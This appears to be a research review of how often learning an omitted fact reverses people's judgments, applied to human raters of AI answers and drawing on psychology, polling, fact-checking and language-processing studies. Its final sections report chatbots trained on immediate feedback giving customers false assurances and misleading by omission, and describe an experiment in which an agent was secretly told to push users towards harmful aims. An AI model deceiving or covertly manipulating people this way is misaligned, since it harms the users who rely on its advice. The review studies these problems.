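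The comparison with a calibrated judge is rougher, because participants reported their confidence on a slider, which may not correspond to a probability. If we treat it as one, readers who were 71% confident should have flipped at most 58% of the time, or 29% if the new arguments had settled the question. The actual rate, about 34%, is within the 58% limit. But the readers' average confidence in their original recommendations fell, whereas for calibrated readers it should have stayed the same. At the end, readers were 67% confident in their final recommendations, which for the flippers were the opposite of their original ones. If flippers and non-flippers were equally confident, average confidence in the original recommendations had fallen to about 55%. Even if the flippers were only 50% sure of their new choice, it had fallen to 67%. This is probably because the researchers chose every added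 argument to oppose what the readers had first been told, and the readers had not allowed for this.

The flip rates of 36% and 32% are for three arguments delivered together. A single omitted fact would probably flip fewer people, since several arguments can together flip a recommendation that none of them would flip alone. No group answered twice without learning anything new, so we also don't know how many people would have changed their recommendation anyway.

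### When people know that something is missing

Experiments by Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, suggest that warning raters that an answer may be incomplete is not enough. Students read about legal disputes and guessed how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. In one case, a union representative sued a drugstore chain for false arrest after a manager called the police on him for talking to employees on the shop floor. All the students read the same background facts, and some then read only one side's arguments. The researchers repeatedly told these students that the jurors had heard both sides.

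The students still leaned towards the side they had heard. When actors delivered the arguments on video, students expected an average of 12.6 votes for the plaintiff if they heard only the plaintiff, 7.7 if they heard only the defendant, and 9.9 if they heard both. The average prediction of who would win therefore changed with the speaker, even though neither speaker had added any facts. Students who heard one side also gave narrower ranges for the likely vote, so they were more confident but no more accurate. In an earlier written version, students who read only the plaintiff's case were clearly less accurate than those who read everything.

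Brenner and colleagues asked some students to rate, before predicting the vote, whether the unseen arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between the predictions of plaintiff-only and defendant-only students fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, these students rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker, so the other students' error probably came more from not thinking about the opposing side than from underestimating it. For raters of AI answers, a question such as "How serious could the missing points be?" may therefore work better than a general warning. But the students were predicting other people's votes, and nobody has shown that the question would change how raters themselves judge an answer.

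In *Less knowledge makes you more certain*, Banerjee and Mukherjee gave 278 students in the United States, Australia and India a summary of the witnesses' evidence from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a jury must decide whether a boy killed his father. One version added details that undermined the evidence. For example, a witness who claimed to have run towards the scene was in his seventies and had difficulty walking. On a five-point scale of whether the boy should be convicted, students who read these details averaged about 2.7, slightly below the neutral point of 3. Students who didn't read them averaged about 3.4.

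Banerjee and Mukherjee conclude that less informed people hold stronger opinions, but their design doesn't really support such a general claim. All the omitted details weakened the case against the boy, so a sensible reader would also have been surer of his guilt without them. The experiment is better evidence that leaving out a few facts can push the average verdict across the neutral line. In a third version, the researchers replaced the relevant details with useless ones, such as the colour of a witness's walls. The average stayed at about 3.4, so the added length did not make the students more cautious.

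Adding a fact can also make people more confident in a judgment that the fact counts against. In four experiments on disputes, McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) found that hearing a weak case for one side often increased people's confidence in the other. This could be reasonable, because someone who expects a strong reply and hears a weak one has learned that there may not be a strong one. Similarly, a rater who has approved the coffee answer and then learns only that coffee can stain teeth may conclude that the answer left out nothing more serious.

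### Early verdicts and biased reading

People also make up their minds sooner than they expect to. Klein and O'Brien (2018), in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, showed participants up to 40 very similar paintings, one at a time, and asked them to say when they knew whether they liked the style. They needed 3.5 paintings on average. Another group, which had seen thumbnails of all the paintings and one at full size, predicted it would take 16.3. The viewers had to sit through all 40 regardless, so impatience doesn't explain the gap. In another study, business students wrote as many application essays as they thought a hiring manager would need to read. They wrote 3.8 on average, but the managers stopped after 2.1.

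FORRT's atlas of replications lists one repeat of this work, from 2024, as successful. The same replication project confirmed only 14 of the 26 findings it tested, so this one is probably more reliable than many in the field. But Klein and O'Brien did not test whether people would revise their early opinions when shown contrary evidence. Their work suggests that people rating AI answers may settle on a verdict well before the end of a long answer. The people who design rating tasks may also overestimate how much background material raters will use.

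Once people lean towards one option, they tend to interpret new information in its favour. Psychologists call this predecisional distortion because it happens before the person decides. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (*The distortion of information during decisions*, 1996) found it both when they gave people a preference in advance and when people formed one during the task.

*Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* (Miller, DeKay and colleagues, 2013) shows how researchers measure this distortion. Students chose between pairs of risky options, such as two urns of marbles in a gambling game. They learned about the urns one item at a time, for example that a winning marble from urn A paid $32 and one from urn B paid $20. After each item, they rated on a nine-point scale which urn that item alone favoured, and said which urn was now in the lead. Everyone eventually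 saw the same items, but the researchers varied whether the first one favoured A or B. A separate group rated every item without making choices, which gave undistorted ratings for comparison.

The choosers rated later items 0.41 points more favourably, on average, to the option that had started ahead. This shift was small, but it applied to several items in a row. The odds of choosing an option were about 4.6 times as high when the first item favoured it as when it favoured the rival, and distortion accounted for a little over half of this effect. In a review of experiments of this type, *Predecisional Information Distortion*, DeKay (2015) reports that changing the order of the items typically moves the share of people choosing an option by 20 to 30 percentage points. Some people would therefore reverse their choice just because they read the same facts in a different order.

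In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) describe a cycle in which people who are more confident in the leading option distort the next item of information more, which increases their confidence further. Strong evidence can still break the cycle. In *Predecisional distortion of product information* (1998), some consumers learned things that put a different brand in the lead, then began to distort information in favour of that brand.

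Distortion effectively lowers a fact's likelihood ratio. Suppose a rater is 70% confident that the coffee answer is acceptable, then learns a fact with a likelihood ratio of 3 against it. A rater who weighs the fact correctly drops to 44% confidence and changes the verdict, while one who treats the ratio as 2 drops only to 54% and keeps it.

These findings seem to conflict with the school experiment, where people who read the two sides in opposite orders reached roughly the same judgment. The format may explain the difference. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which early preferences stopped affecting the final choice once people could read everything about one option on one page and everything about the other on the next. Participants in the school experiment also read one side's whole case at a time. If this explanation is right, an omitted fact may have less effect when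 it is mixed in with an answer's other points than when it is presented separately.

### Facts that people choose to wait for

The same fact can also have more influence when people have waited for it. Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, asked students to imagine seeing a half-price CD player on sale for $120 just after their amplifier had broken. When students knew the repair would cost $90, 91% would still buy the player. Another group knew only that the repair might cost $90, depending on the warranty, and 69% of them chose to wait a day to find out. They then learned that they had to pay it. Including those who had decided without waiting, only 55% of this group would buy the player. The difference implies that at least 36% of people would buy in one version but not the other, although the repair bill was the same in both.

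Waiting for information can push decisions in either direction. When students acted as loan officers, 29% approved a mortgage for an applicant with an unpaid $5,000 debt. Total approvals rose to 56% when students were at first unsure whether the debt was $5,000 or $25,000 and could wait to find out. Those who waited learned it was $5,000, the better of the two possibilities, and 72% of them approved the loan. In another version, the alternative was $1,000, so $5,000 was the worse possibility, and only 29% of those who waited approved.

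Bastardi and Shafir think that people who wait for a piece of information infer that it must matter, and then act on that inference. In a variation that supports this, the stated reason for waiting was that the shops had already closed. About as many students waited, but most of them then bought the CD player despite the repair bill.

Raters who search for a missing fact may therefore give it more weight than raters who simply receive it. A study that supplies the facts could underestimate how often raters flip when they can do their own research, as the crowd workers in the DeepMind experiments could. But supplying a fact can also exaggerate its importance. In one version of the CD problem, the students had no option to wait. They read that the repair cost was uncertain and then immediately that it was $90, and 75% bought the player instead of 91%. Raising the question first seems to have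 made the answer more influential. A rater who reads "Here is a fact the answer left out" may likewise give that fact extra weight. Researchers could control for this by giving the comparison group a trivial fact with the same introduction.

### Switching after a single counterargument

For decades, pollsters have asked people for an opinion, presented one argument against it and asked whether they still hold that opinion. In a 2017 survey for the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy organisation, 28% of people who wanted all private health plans to cover maternity care abandoned their position after hearing that some people would then pay for benefits they didn't use. Among opponents, 43% abandoned their position after hearing that, without the requirement, maternity cover could become unaffordable for some people who needed it.

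In *Taking Another Look at Counterarguments*, Marshall (2018) collected 287 such counterarguments from American polls between 1973 and 2018. On average, 38% of people switched, but the rate for individual counterarguments ranged from 2% to 86%. These polls are closer to the one-fact design than the school experiment is, but 38% is not necessarily a good estimate of how often one omitted fact flips a judgment of an AI answer.

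Marshall's switching rate is probably too high. Marshall counts people as having switched if they changed sides, moved to "don't know" or refused to answer. The pollsters picked arguments against whatever the person had just said, and some of those arguments were predictions or slogans more than facts. Questions that begin "What if you heard that..." also invite a change of answer. The switching rate was about four points higher for each counterargument a person had already faced in the same set, and about nine points higher in online surveys than in others. Nobody asked a comparison group the original question twice.

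Experiments with randomly assigned groups suggest that single messages have less effect. *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (Coppock, 2016) reports 20 survey experiments in which people's political views shifted slightly in the direction of the information they received. Small shifts can still flip people who are close to the middle. Marshall's data are consistent with this, since people switched less often when they held an opinion strongly or were asked about familiar topics such as war or retirement.

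The switching rate also depends on which side people start from. In a study of political tolerance in Russia in the 1990s, Gibson asked people whether the authorities should be allowed to keep a group they disliked off the ballot, then presented three counterarguments to their answer. According to Wikisum's *Gibson*, old notes by graduate students that the site's host does not vouch for, the share of intolerant answers fell from about 67% to 50%, and the share of tolerant answers from about 23% to 13%. If those figures are right, roughly a quarter of the intolerant people gave up their position, compared with more than two-fifths of the tolerant ones.

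Marshall found a similar but smaller asymmetry across his polls, where people who had supported a proposal switched about five points more often than people who had opposed it. The maternity question showed the opposite pattern, so this is only a tendency. If people reverse approvals of AI answers more readily than rejections, a study that starts mostly with approvals will report a higher flip rate than one that starts with an even mix. The opposing arguments may also differ in strength, so it is hard to attribute the asymmetry to the people alone.

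### How far the results apply to raters of AI answers

Most of these experiments asked for opinions, such as whether a fictional school should merge. That question has no correct answer, so Gehlbach and colleagues could not say whether the flips improved anyone's judgment. A rater checking a medical answer can be wrong, so one might hope that a decisive fact would settle the matter.

*Cognitive bias and attitude distortion of a priority decision* gives some reason to doubt that clearly stating a decisive fact will always correct a wrong judgment. Participants chose between two ways of letting each doctor see more patients, from 15 to 30 or from 25 to 55. The increase from 15 to 30 saves more doctors, 3.34 for every 100 patients against 2.19, but most participants chose the other option. The researchers then explained the calculation and its result to half of the participants. When everyone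 chose again, 76% of the informed group still chose the worse option, compared with 80% of a group that had answered trivia questions instead. Some people may have skipped or distrusted the arithmetic, and a plain warning about coffee and hypertension is easier to absorb.

The stakes were also low. Klein and O'Brien expect people to gather more information before a serious decision, but they did not test this. Money may not be enough to make people even-handed. DeKay cites experiments in which predecisional distortion persisted even though participants could earn more by being accurate. Practice seems to help a little. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, distortion shrank over four similar problems but did not disappear. Paid raters who judge hundreds of answers might improve further, or they might only become faster.

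Expertise has mixed effects. Boyle and colleagues report average distortion of 15% of the possible maximum among physicians, about the same among auditors, and 31% among mock jurors. DeKay notes that studies of physicians did not find the usual advantage for early information. In one study, later information had more influence, perhaps because the researchers asked more questions about it.

The raters' existing opinions may matter more than any of this. Readers had no prior opinion of the fictional school, and three arguments flipped about a third of them. A rater who has never thought about coffee and blood pressure also has no prior opinion and might flip fairly easily, but one who has had high blood pressure and drunk coffee for 20 years probably won't.

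## What fact-checking shows about context that changes a verdict

Fact-checkers often deal with statements that are accurate but misleading because they leave something out, so their work is a good place to look for verdicts that depend on one missing fact.

### How fact-checkers treat half-truths

Every short statement leaves something out, so a fact-checker has to decide which omissions matter. Omissions range from harmless summarising to deliberate manipulation, as Wang, Wang and colleagues point out in *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025). *Beware of deception* (Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly change its meaning. Its example is the claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for an online census in 2023. It leaves out that the government would provide the gadgets, so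 readers may think they have to buy one.

A television ad by the Florida Democratic Party said that Governor Rick Scott had cut education to pay for more tax breaks for "big, powerful, well-connected corporations". Some such corporations did receive tax breaks, so a checker who looked no further might rate the ad true. But the ad left out that many other types of business benefited too, and the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact rated it "half-true".

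PolitiFact published only its final verdict, so the earlier "true" is a guess at what a less careful checker would have concluded. PolitiFact also objected that the link between the tax cuts and the education cuts was less clear than the ad implied, so we can't tell whether the fact about other businesses would have changed the verdict by itself.

A rater who can only choose between "accurate" and "inaccurate" must count a half-truth as one or the other. Learning about the other businesses flips the verdict only if the rater counts half-truths as inaccurate. PolitiFact avoids this problem by using six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire". Of the roughly 12,800 rulings that Singamsetty and colleagues used, 37% were "half-true" or "barely true", the two ratings they treat as half-truths. But fact-checkers choose statements that look doubtful, and these ratings also cover exaggeration, so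 37% is a poor estimate of how often ordinary statements mislead by omission.

The same study offers some evidence that a single fact can often decide a verdict. A program cut each of PolitiFact's explanations, which averaged six sentences, to one or two. Two evaluators judged that the shortened explanation was enough to predict the verdict for 568 of 600 claims (about 95%). However, the study did not record the evaluators' own opinions of the claims before and after they read the explanations.

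### Why an average change in belief is not a flip rate

In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned people to see a piece of misinformation, the misinformation followed by a fact-check, or neither. The misinformation alone increased false belief by less than 0.07 points on a five-point scale, while the fact-checks reduced it by 0.59 points. Most of the fact-checks' effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. In a later experiment with a simulated Facebook news feed, Porter and Wood found that fact-checks had about the same average effect.

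It is tempting to read 0.59 points as a sign that many people changed their verdict, but the average is compatible with almost any flip rate. Suppose 100 raters score their belief in a claim from 1 to 5, and we count a score of 4 or 5 as accepting it. All of the following changes lower the average score by 0.6 points:

| What happens to the 100 raters | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 60 drop from 5 to 4 | 0% |
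| 15 drop from 5 to 1 | 15% |
| 60 drop from 4 to 3 | 60% |
| 80 drop from 4 to 3 and 20 rise from 3 to 4 | 100% |

To calculate limits on the flip rate, we need the share of people in each group who accepted the claim. An average score doesn't give that share, but researchers who have kept the individual scores could find it by counting how many fall on each side of the cut-off.

Most corrections also contradict a false statement, so someone who believes the correction has to give up the statement. But a rater can accept the warning about severe hypertension and still think every sentence in the coffee answer is accurate. That rater may change the verdict only if the task asks whether the answer is good enough.

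### Community Notes

Community Notes lets users of the social network X (formerly Twitter) write notes on misleading posts. Contributors select their reasons for calling a post misleading from a list that includes "missing important context". Pröllochs (2022) studied the system when it was a pilot called Birdwatch and found that this was one of the three most common reasons, along with factual errors and unverified claims presented as facts.

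In four surveys that Twitter reported in 2022, people who saw a note were on average 20–40% less likely to agree with the substance of a potentially misleading post than people who saw the post alone. This is a relative reduction between groups, so if half of the readers agreed without a note, 30–40% would agree with one. The flip rate would then be at least 10% for the smaller reduction and at least 20% for the larger, but the same totals could also occur with a flip rate of 80% or more.

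Twitter's figure combines notes about missing context with notes about false statements, so it doesn't show the effect of missing context alone. The facts in the notes are also heavily selected. Someone has to think a post is misleading and look for a fact that exposes it, and the system displays the note only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Facts selected this way should change more minds than most of the facts a post leaves out.

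### Removing evidence instead of adding it

Researchers can also start with enough evidence to check a claim and then remove part of it. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues did this with claims and evidence from Wikipedia in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022). For example, a sentence saying that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 1935 refutes the claim that he discovered it in 2005. Without the words "in 1935", the sentence no longer shows whether the claim is true.

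A program deleted either a whole sentence or an optional phrase, such as a date, a number or an adjective, from the evidence. Three crowd workers then judged whether the remaining evidence was enough to verify the claim, without using their own knowledge of the subject. They agreed closely, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows how often the majority judged the remaining evidence insufficient. Each percentage is based on 600 cases, and the names refer to the three collections of claims.

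| Collection | After losing a sentence | After losing a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 72.3% | 67.8% |
| HoVer | 90.5% | 67.5% |
| VitaminC | not tested | 72.7% |

Removing a sentence made the evidence insufficient more often than removing a phrase, but the difference was large only in HoVer, whose claims combine facts from two to four sentences. In 30% of the cases where workers thought a missing sentence made no difference, the reason was that the remaining text repeated its information. This was the reason for only 3% of such phrases, and nearly all the others were irrelevant to the claim.

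The deleted words were still on the workers' screens, marked in red, so the workers, unlike a rater reading the coffee answer, did not have to notice the omissions themselves. The experiment therefore measures how often people consider a fact necessary once they have seen it, which is closer to rating an answer after a researcher has supplied the omitted fact than to ordinary rating.

The percentages would probably be lower for facts removed at random. Atanasova and colleagues first ran each shortened text through three AI models, then selected equal numbers of cases in which all three classified the evidence as still sufficient, all three classified it as insufficient, and the models disagreed. The workers found the evidence insufficient in 43%, 97% and 82% of these cases respectively, so the overall figure of 74% is an average over this artificial mix. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence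 Insufficiency* (2026) argues that for automated fact-checkers, too, the way researchers construct cases of missing evidence determines what the results can show.

The models' mistakes matter if developers want AI to detect omissions for human raters. When all three models classified the evidence as sufficient, the workers disagreed in 69% of the cases with a missing sentence and 26% of those with a missing phrase. The models were worst at detecting a missing adverb (21% accuracy) and best at detecting a missing date (63%). They were small by today's standards, so newer ones may do better.

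The researchers tried to avoid deletions that would turn support into refutation or the reverse, so the typical change was from a definite verdict to "not enough information". Restoring the fact moves a rater from "not enough information" to a definite verdict. That is a flip on a three-way scale, but we learn little from it about raters who are confident in a verdict and then reverse it.

### News previews that mislead by omission

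People on social media often look only at a news story's headline and picture. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when such a preview gives an impression that the full article would overturn. One preview in their collection pairs a photograph with a headline about members of the Turkish military standing guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square, which suggests that soldiers are keeping order. The article explains that part of the military had just attempted a coup, in which more than 265 people died.

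The researchers' definition of "misleading" is close to that of a flip. They count a preview as misleading if the article substantially revises or overturns the reader's main judgments, such as what kind of event it was or who was responsible, but not if the article only adds detail. However, the reader was an AI model, GPT-4.1, which described what someone would conclude from the preview and then from the article, and decided whether the two conclusions differed enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the same previews independently. The two models agreed on more than 84% of them, and the researchers discarded the rest.

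Three people then checked the labels on the 1,000 previews in the test set. They saw each preview, its article, the model's two interpretations and its final judgment, and said whether they agreed with the judgment. The reported accuracy was 94%. This is weaker support than it sounds, because people who have just read a plausible explanation may accept it, and because the researchers had already removed the cases on which the two models disagreed. Nobody asked the three people what they thought of each preview before they saw the article.

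One annotator disagreed about the Turkish preview. This person had already connected the soldiers with a major military operation, so the article did not overturn their reading. The other annotators had read the headline as a routine scene. Because the coup was background knowledge for one reader and a missing fact for others, anyone reporting a flip rate has to describe the raters as well as the facts.

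Li and colleagues balanced the collection so that half of the 6,000 previews are misleading, so that share doesn't show how common misleading previews are. An AI judge classified the 500 misleading previews in the test set by their main problem, using five categories drawn up by human experts. It classified 323 of them (65%) as missing background or conditions. The other categories included misleading impressions of cause, timing or scale.

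GPT-5 rewrote each of the 500 misleading headlines, adding at most three words to its length. After the rewrite, 78% of the previews no longer counted as misleading, or 54% if the new headline also had to keep the original style and structure. The AI models again judged which rewrites had worked, although human checkers agreed with 95% of the corrections in a sample of 100. These results suggest that omitting even a short fact can decide a reader's impression, but they don't isolate the effect of adding one fact, because a rewrite can also remove or replace words.

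### Sentences written to weaken a conclusion

Researchers in language processing have a large collection of single sentences that change how likely a conclusion seems. They call this reasoning defeasible inference, meaning that a conclusion is reasonable given what we know now, but we may have to give it up later. Philosophers have studied it for much longer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes how AI pioneers found in the 1960s that they needed to represent it too.

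*NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) gives an example in which a group of people are sitting around a rectangular table. They may be having a work meeting, but learning that they are toddlers makes that less likely.

*Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) divides such an example into a premise (the people at the table), a hypothesis (the meeting) and an update (they are toddlers). The update has to be consistent with the premise. It is a weakener if it makes the hypothesis seem less likely to a person, and a strengthener if it makes the hypothesis seem more likely. A weakener only has to lower the person's confidence, not flip their judgment.

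Rudinger and colleagues recruited 230 crowd workers who had passed a test. The workers received hypotheses about photographs, everyday events and social norms, and wrote one update meant to strengthen each hypothesis and one meant to weaken it. An update could not contradict the premise or simply deny the hypothesis, and workers could say that no update was possible. Three people then rated each update on a five-point scale from "weakens a lot" to "strengthens a lot".

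| Subject of the hypothesis | Weakeners that raters judged to weaken it | Strengtheners that raters judged to strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 77.2% | 89.7% |
| Everyday events | 69.0% | 87.4% |
| Social norms | 84.6% | 90.1% |

Even when someone wrote a statement to weaken a conclusion, raters did not judge that it did so in 15% to 31% of cases. Usually the raters disagreed with each other, but they judged that 11% of the statements meant to weaken conclusions about everyday events strengthened them instead.

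The workers wrote these sentences to weaken a judgment, and the researchers asked for equal numbers of each kind, so we can't conclude that an ordinary fact weakens a judgment 70% or 80% of the time. Only about 1% or 2% of the updates turned out to be neutral. If we collected true facts about the people at the table without trying to prove anything, most of them, such as the colour of the chairs, would probably not affect whether we believed they were in a meeting. To estimate an ordinary flip rate, we would need to know the share of neutral facts, and this method removes nearly all of them.

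The choice of hypotheses also makes it easier for updates to change a rater's judgment. For the photographs, Rudinger and colleagues mostly chose hypotheses that the premise neither established nor ruled out, so a rater has little reason to be sure of them. As shown earlier, uncertain judgments need much less evidence to flip. The researchers also warn that people asked to write sentences tend to repeat a few obvious answers, whereas the facts missing from an AI answer may be the ones that don't come to mind easily.

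In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) rephrased updates from this collection without changing their effect on the hypothesis, and also rephrased problems from another dataset. No AI model they tested was fully consistent across phrasings. If human raters are also sensitive to phrasing, researchers who word each omitted fact in only one way could mistake the effect of the wording for the effect of the fact.

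A smaller test in the same paper by Rudinger and colleagues comes much closer to measuring how often a missing fact flips a judgment of AI output. They had GPT-2, an early language model, write updates about the photographs without seeing the premise. People then judged whether each update did what it was supposed to do, first seeing only the hypothesis and then seeing the premise too. The update passed both times in 47.8% of cases and failed both times in 34.1%. In 12.4% it passed only without the premise, and in 5.7% it passed only with it.

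With one sentence of context added, the verdict therefore differed in about 18% of cases, while the share of approvals fell by less than seven points. This resembles the flip rate we are looking for, and the premise was not written to change anyone's mind about the update. But the verdicts were about single sentences, not answers to questions, and GPT-2 wrote those sentences without seeing the premise, which made them more likely to clash with it. Some of the 18% is also probably inconsistency, because the same updates were never judged twice with the same information, and raters had failed to agree on about 9% of the human-written updates about photographs, averaged over the two kinds.

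### When annotators read the same passage

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on AI answers. The researchers collected 170 AI answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media and split them into 1,913 claims. Three professional annotators checked each claim against up to ten web pages the researchers had selected, and recorded the passage that settled it. The pages supported 48.6% of the claims, refuted 13.1% and did not settle 29.2%. The rest were opinions or other statements that nobody could check.

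Two new annotators later relabelled 50 of the claims. They received the passage behind the original judgment instead of a set of pages. Both agreed with the original label on 47 of the 50 claims (94%). With so few claims, the true rate could plausibly be from about 84% to 98%.

Only 6% of the claims produced any disagreement when everyone read the same passage, which suggests that people seldom disagree about what a relevant passage means for a claim, at least when the claim is short and factual. Many disagreements about the accuracy of AI answers may therefore arise because raters have read different things. Suppose that annotators who searched for themselves disagreed on 20% of the same claims. Different evidence could then account for roughly 14 of those 20 percentage points, and supplying the passage might flip many of the dissenting verdicts.

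The 20% is invented, however, because Niwa and colleagues do not report a comparison in which the new annotators worked without the passage. At the original annotation cost of about $2.50 per judgment, it would cost only around $5,000 to have two people label 500 claims with the passage and two others label them without it.

The researchers' rule for combining labels already treats some disagreements as cases of missing information. When one annotator said "not enough information" and another found a passage that supported or refuted the claim, the rule kept the definite verdict because it came with evidence. This is sensible if the first annotator overlooked the passage, but less so if they read it and didn't think it settled the claim, and the final label doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

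The sample of 50 may also have been easier than the full set. Annotators judged the evidence insufficient for 29.2% of all claims and recorded no passage for them. Those claims would have had no passage to show the new annotators, so the relabelled sample may have come mostly from claims with a clear answer.

High agreement also doesn't mean that annotators would keep their verdict if they learned another fact. The original annotators read the pages in order and stopped as soon as they could decide. If the third page supported a claim and the seventh added an important qualification, they might never have reached the seventh. The new annotators would then have seen only the passage from the third page, and they could all have agreed on a verdict that they would all have changed after reading the seventh.

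Some labels depend heavily on which pages were in the set. If a claim said that something had not happened, such as that Japan's weather agency had not announced an early start to extreme heat, annotators marked it as supported when none of the pages mentioned the event. One more page reporting the announcement would reverse that verdict.

The annotators read the whole answer and recorded whether each claim was central to the question, but they gave verdicts only on individual claims. So they could have agreed on every claim in the coffee answer without having to decide whether the answer needed a warning.

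## What raters do when a missing fact about an AI answer is revealed

Very few researchers have asked people to judge an AI system's advice, told them a fact the advice had omitted or got wrong, and then asked them to judge it again. The study that comes closest uses shopping advice, where the product either meets the customer's requirement or doesn't.

### Shopping advice before and after the purchase

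In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) set up an imaginary online shop where a chatbot helps customers choose between three versions of a product, such as a television. The chatbot has a table of the features, and the customer has to ask about them. The researchers suspected that training a chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation teaches it to please customers who don't yet know what they have bought.

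To test this, they trained two chatbots from Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024. A larger AI model played a customer who visited two shops and chose the one whose service it preferred. The immediate-feedback chatbot learned from choices the simulated customer made straight after the conversation, and the hindsight chatbot learned from choices the customer made after finding out whether its purchase met the requirement. In a small separate check of ten scenarios, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as most of the 30 people who judged each one.

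The researchers then recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one shopping task with one of the chatbots:

1. The participant saw three items and a requirement, such as 8K resolution.
2. The participant asked the chatbot about the feature, the price or both. The researchers had generated its replies in advance.
3. The participant bought an item or nothing, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.
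4. Buyers learned whether their item met the requirement. People who had bought nothing learned nothing new.
5. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers decided whether to keep the item or return it.

Ten people used each chatbot in each of ten scenarios. Liang and colleagues call the share of returned items the regret rate. They also scored each customer's actual outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an item that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable item scored up to 1, and less if a cheaper one would also have met the requirement.

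| | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| How well customers really did | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The first ratings do not show the difference between the chatbots. Liang and colleagues found that users of the hindsight chatbot who were more satisfied at first had also tended to make better purchases, but they found no significant relationship between initial satisfaction and purchase quality among users of the immediate-feedback chatbot.

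### How far regret resembles a flip

Someone who buys the television on the chatbot's advice has judged it suitable. They then learn one true, relevant fact and can reverse their decision. The 64% figure is therefore the closest available to a flip rate for AI advice, although it reflects judgments of the television more than of the chatbot's answer.

The regret rate is calculated only among buyers, because only they could return a purchase. It therefore resembles the flip rate among approvals and excludes flips from rejection to approval. Anyone the chatbot talked out of buying a suitable television never learned that it was suitable.

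Liang and colleagues do not report how many people bought something, but the scores for how well customers did limit the possible range. With the immediate-feedback chatbot, the scores had a mean of −0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.87. If the scores cover everyone in the group, at least 78% of people must have bought something, and about half of the group (47% to 52%) must have bought an item that failed the requirement. With the hindsight chatbot, the mean of 0.43 and standard deviation of 0.60 imply that only 6% to 15% bought an unsuitable item.

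The same calculation suggests that some people returned items that did meet the requirement. At most 15% of the hindsight chatbot's buyers can have had an unsuitable item, yet 23% returned theirs, so at least about a third of the returns must have come from buyers who had learned that their item was suitable. Perhaps they thought they had paid too much, or the offer of a return gave them second thoughts. The experiment had no comparison group that could return items without learning anything new about them, so it can't show how many people would have done so anyway.

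The satisfaction ratings alone would not have shown these changes of mind. Average satisfaction with the hindsight chatbot barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, even though almost a quarter of buyers returned their item. The averages also include people who bought nothing and had no new reason to change their rating. If their ratings stayed the same, satisfaction among the immediate-feedback chatbot's buyers fell by more than the reported 1.09 points, possibly by as much as 1.4.

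A calibrated buyer who chooses only items that seem more likely than not to meet the requirement should be right more than half the time. The immediate-feedback chatbot's buyers were probably right no more than half the time, since roughly 50% to 60% of them had an unsuitable item. The hindsight chatbot's buyers were right at least 85% of the time. The researchers assigned people to the chatbots at random and gave both groups the same scenarios, so differences between the people are unlikely to explain the gap.

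A flip rate therefore depends on both the raters and the AI system. If a company replaced its model, a flip rate measured with the old one might be of little use in predicting how the same raters would do with the new one. A low rate could mean that the raters are careful, or just that the answers are good enough that careless approval is usually right.

### False advice and incomplete advice

We can't attribute the 64% to omissions, because the chatbot often said false things. In one example, a simulated customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommends one for $1,010 and says it has 8K, although the chatbot's table doesn't specify the resolution. The customer buys it.

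*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, counted such claims in the same imaginary shop. When the chatbot's table showed that the cheapest item lacked the feature the customer wanted, the chatbot claimed otherwise in 12% of cases before training on immediate feedback and in 68% afterwards. When the table did not specify the feature, false assurances rose from 21% to 84%. An AI judge classified the claims, and the researchers had designed the scenarios to elicit deceptive ones, so these rates may differ from those in the human experiment. But they suggest that the outcome often contradicted the chatbot's advice rather than supplying a fact it had left out.

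This matters because a false claim gives people a reason to feel deceived, so they may react to it more strongly than to an omission. *Machine Bullshit* also covers "paltering", or misleading people with literally true statements. Its example is saying that a fund has historically had strong returns without mentioning the high risks. An experiment that used only this kind of advice would be closer to the coffee answer.

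Raters can learn the outcome and still miss an omission. Liang and colleagues describe a hindsight-trained chatbot helping a simulated customer find the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. It recommended a $950 model as the only suitable option and did not mention a $770 model that also had them. The customer bought the $950 one. In the human experiment, buyers learned only about the item they had bought, so this buyer would have learned that the racks were adjustable and would probably have been satisfied. Learning about the cheaper dishwasher might have changed the verdict.

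### Learning about an adviser's motive

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, also asked people about the same advice before and after a revelation. In their experiment, 488 Americans each discussed a question of their choice with an AI agent built on one of Google's Gemini models. The topics included overwork, data privacy and whether AI can help with decisions. The researchers had secretly instructed the agent to push each person towards a harmful aim, such as risky financial decisions for someone who wanted help managing money.

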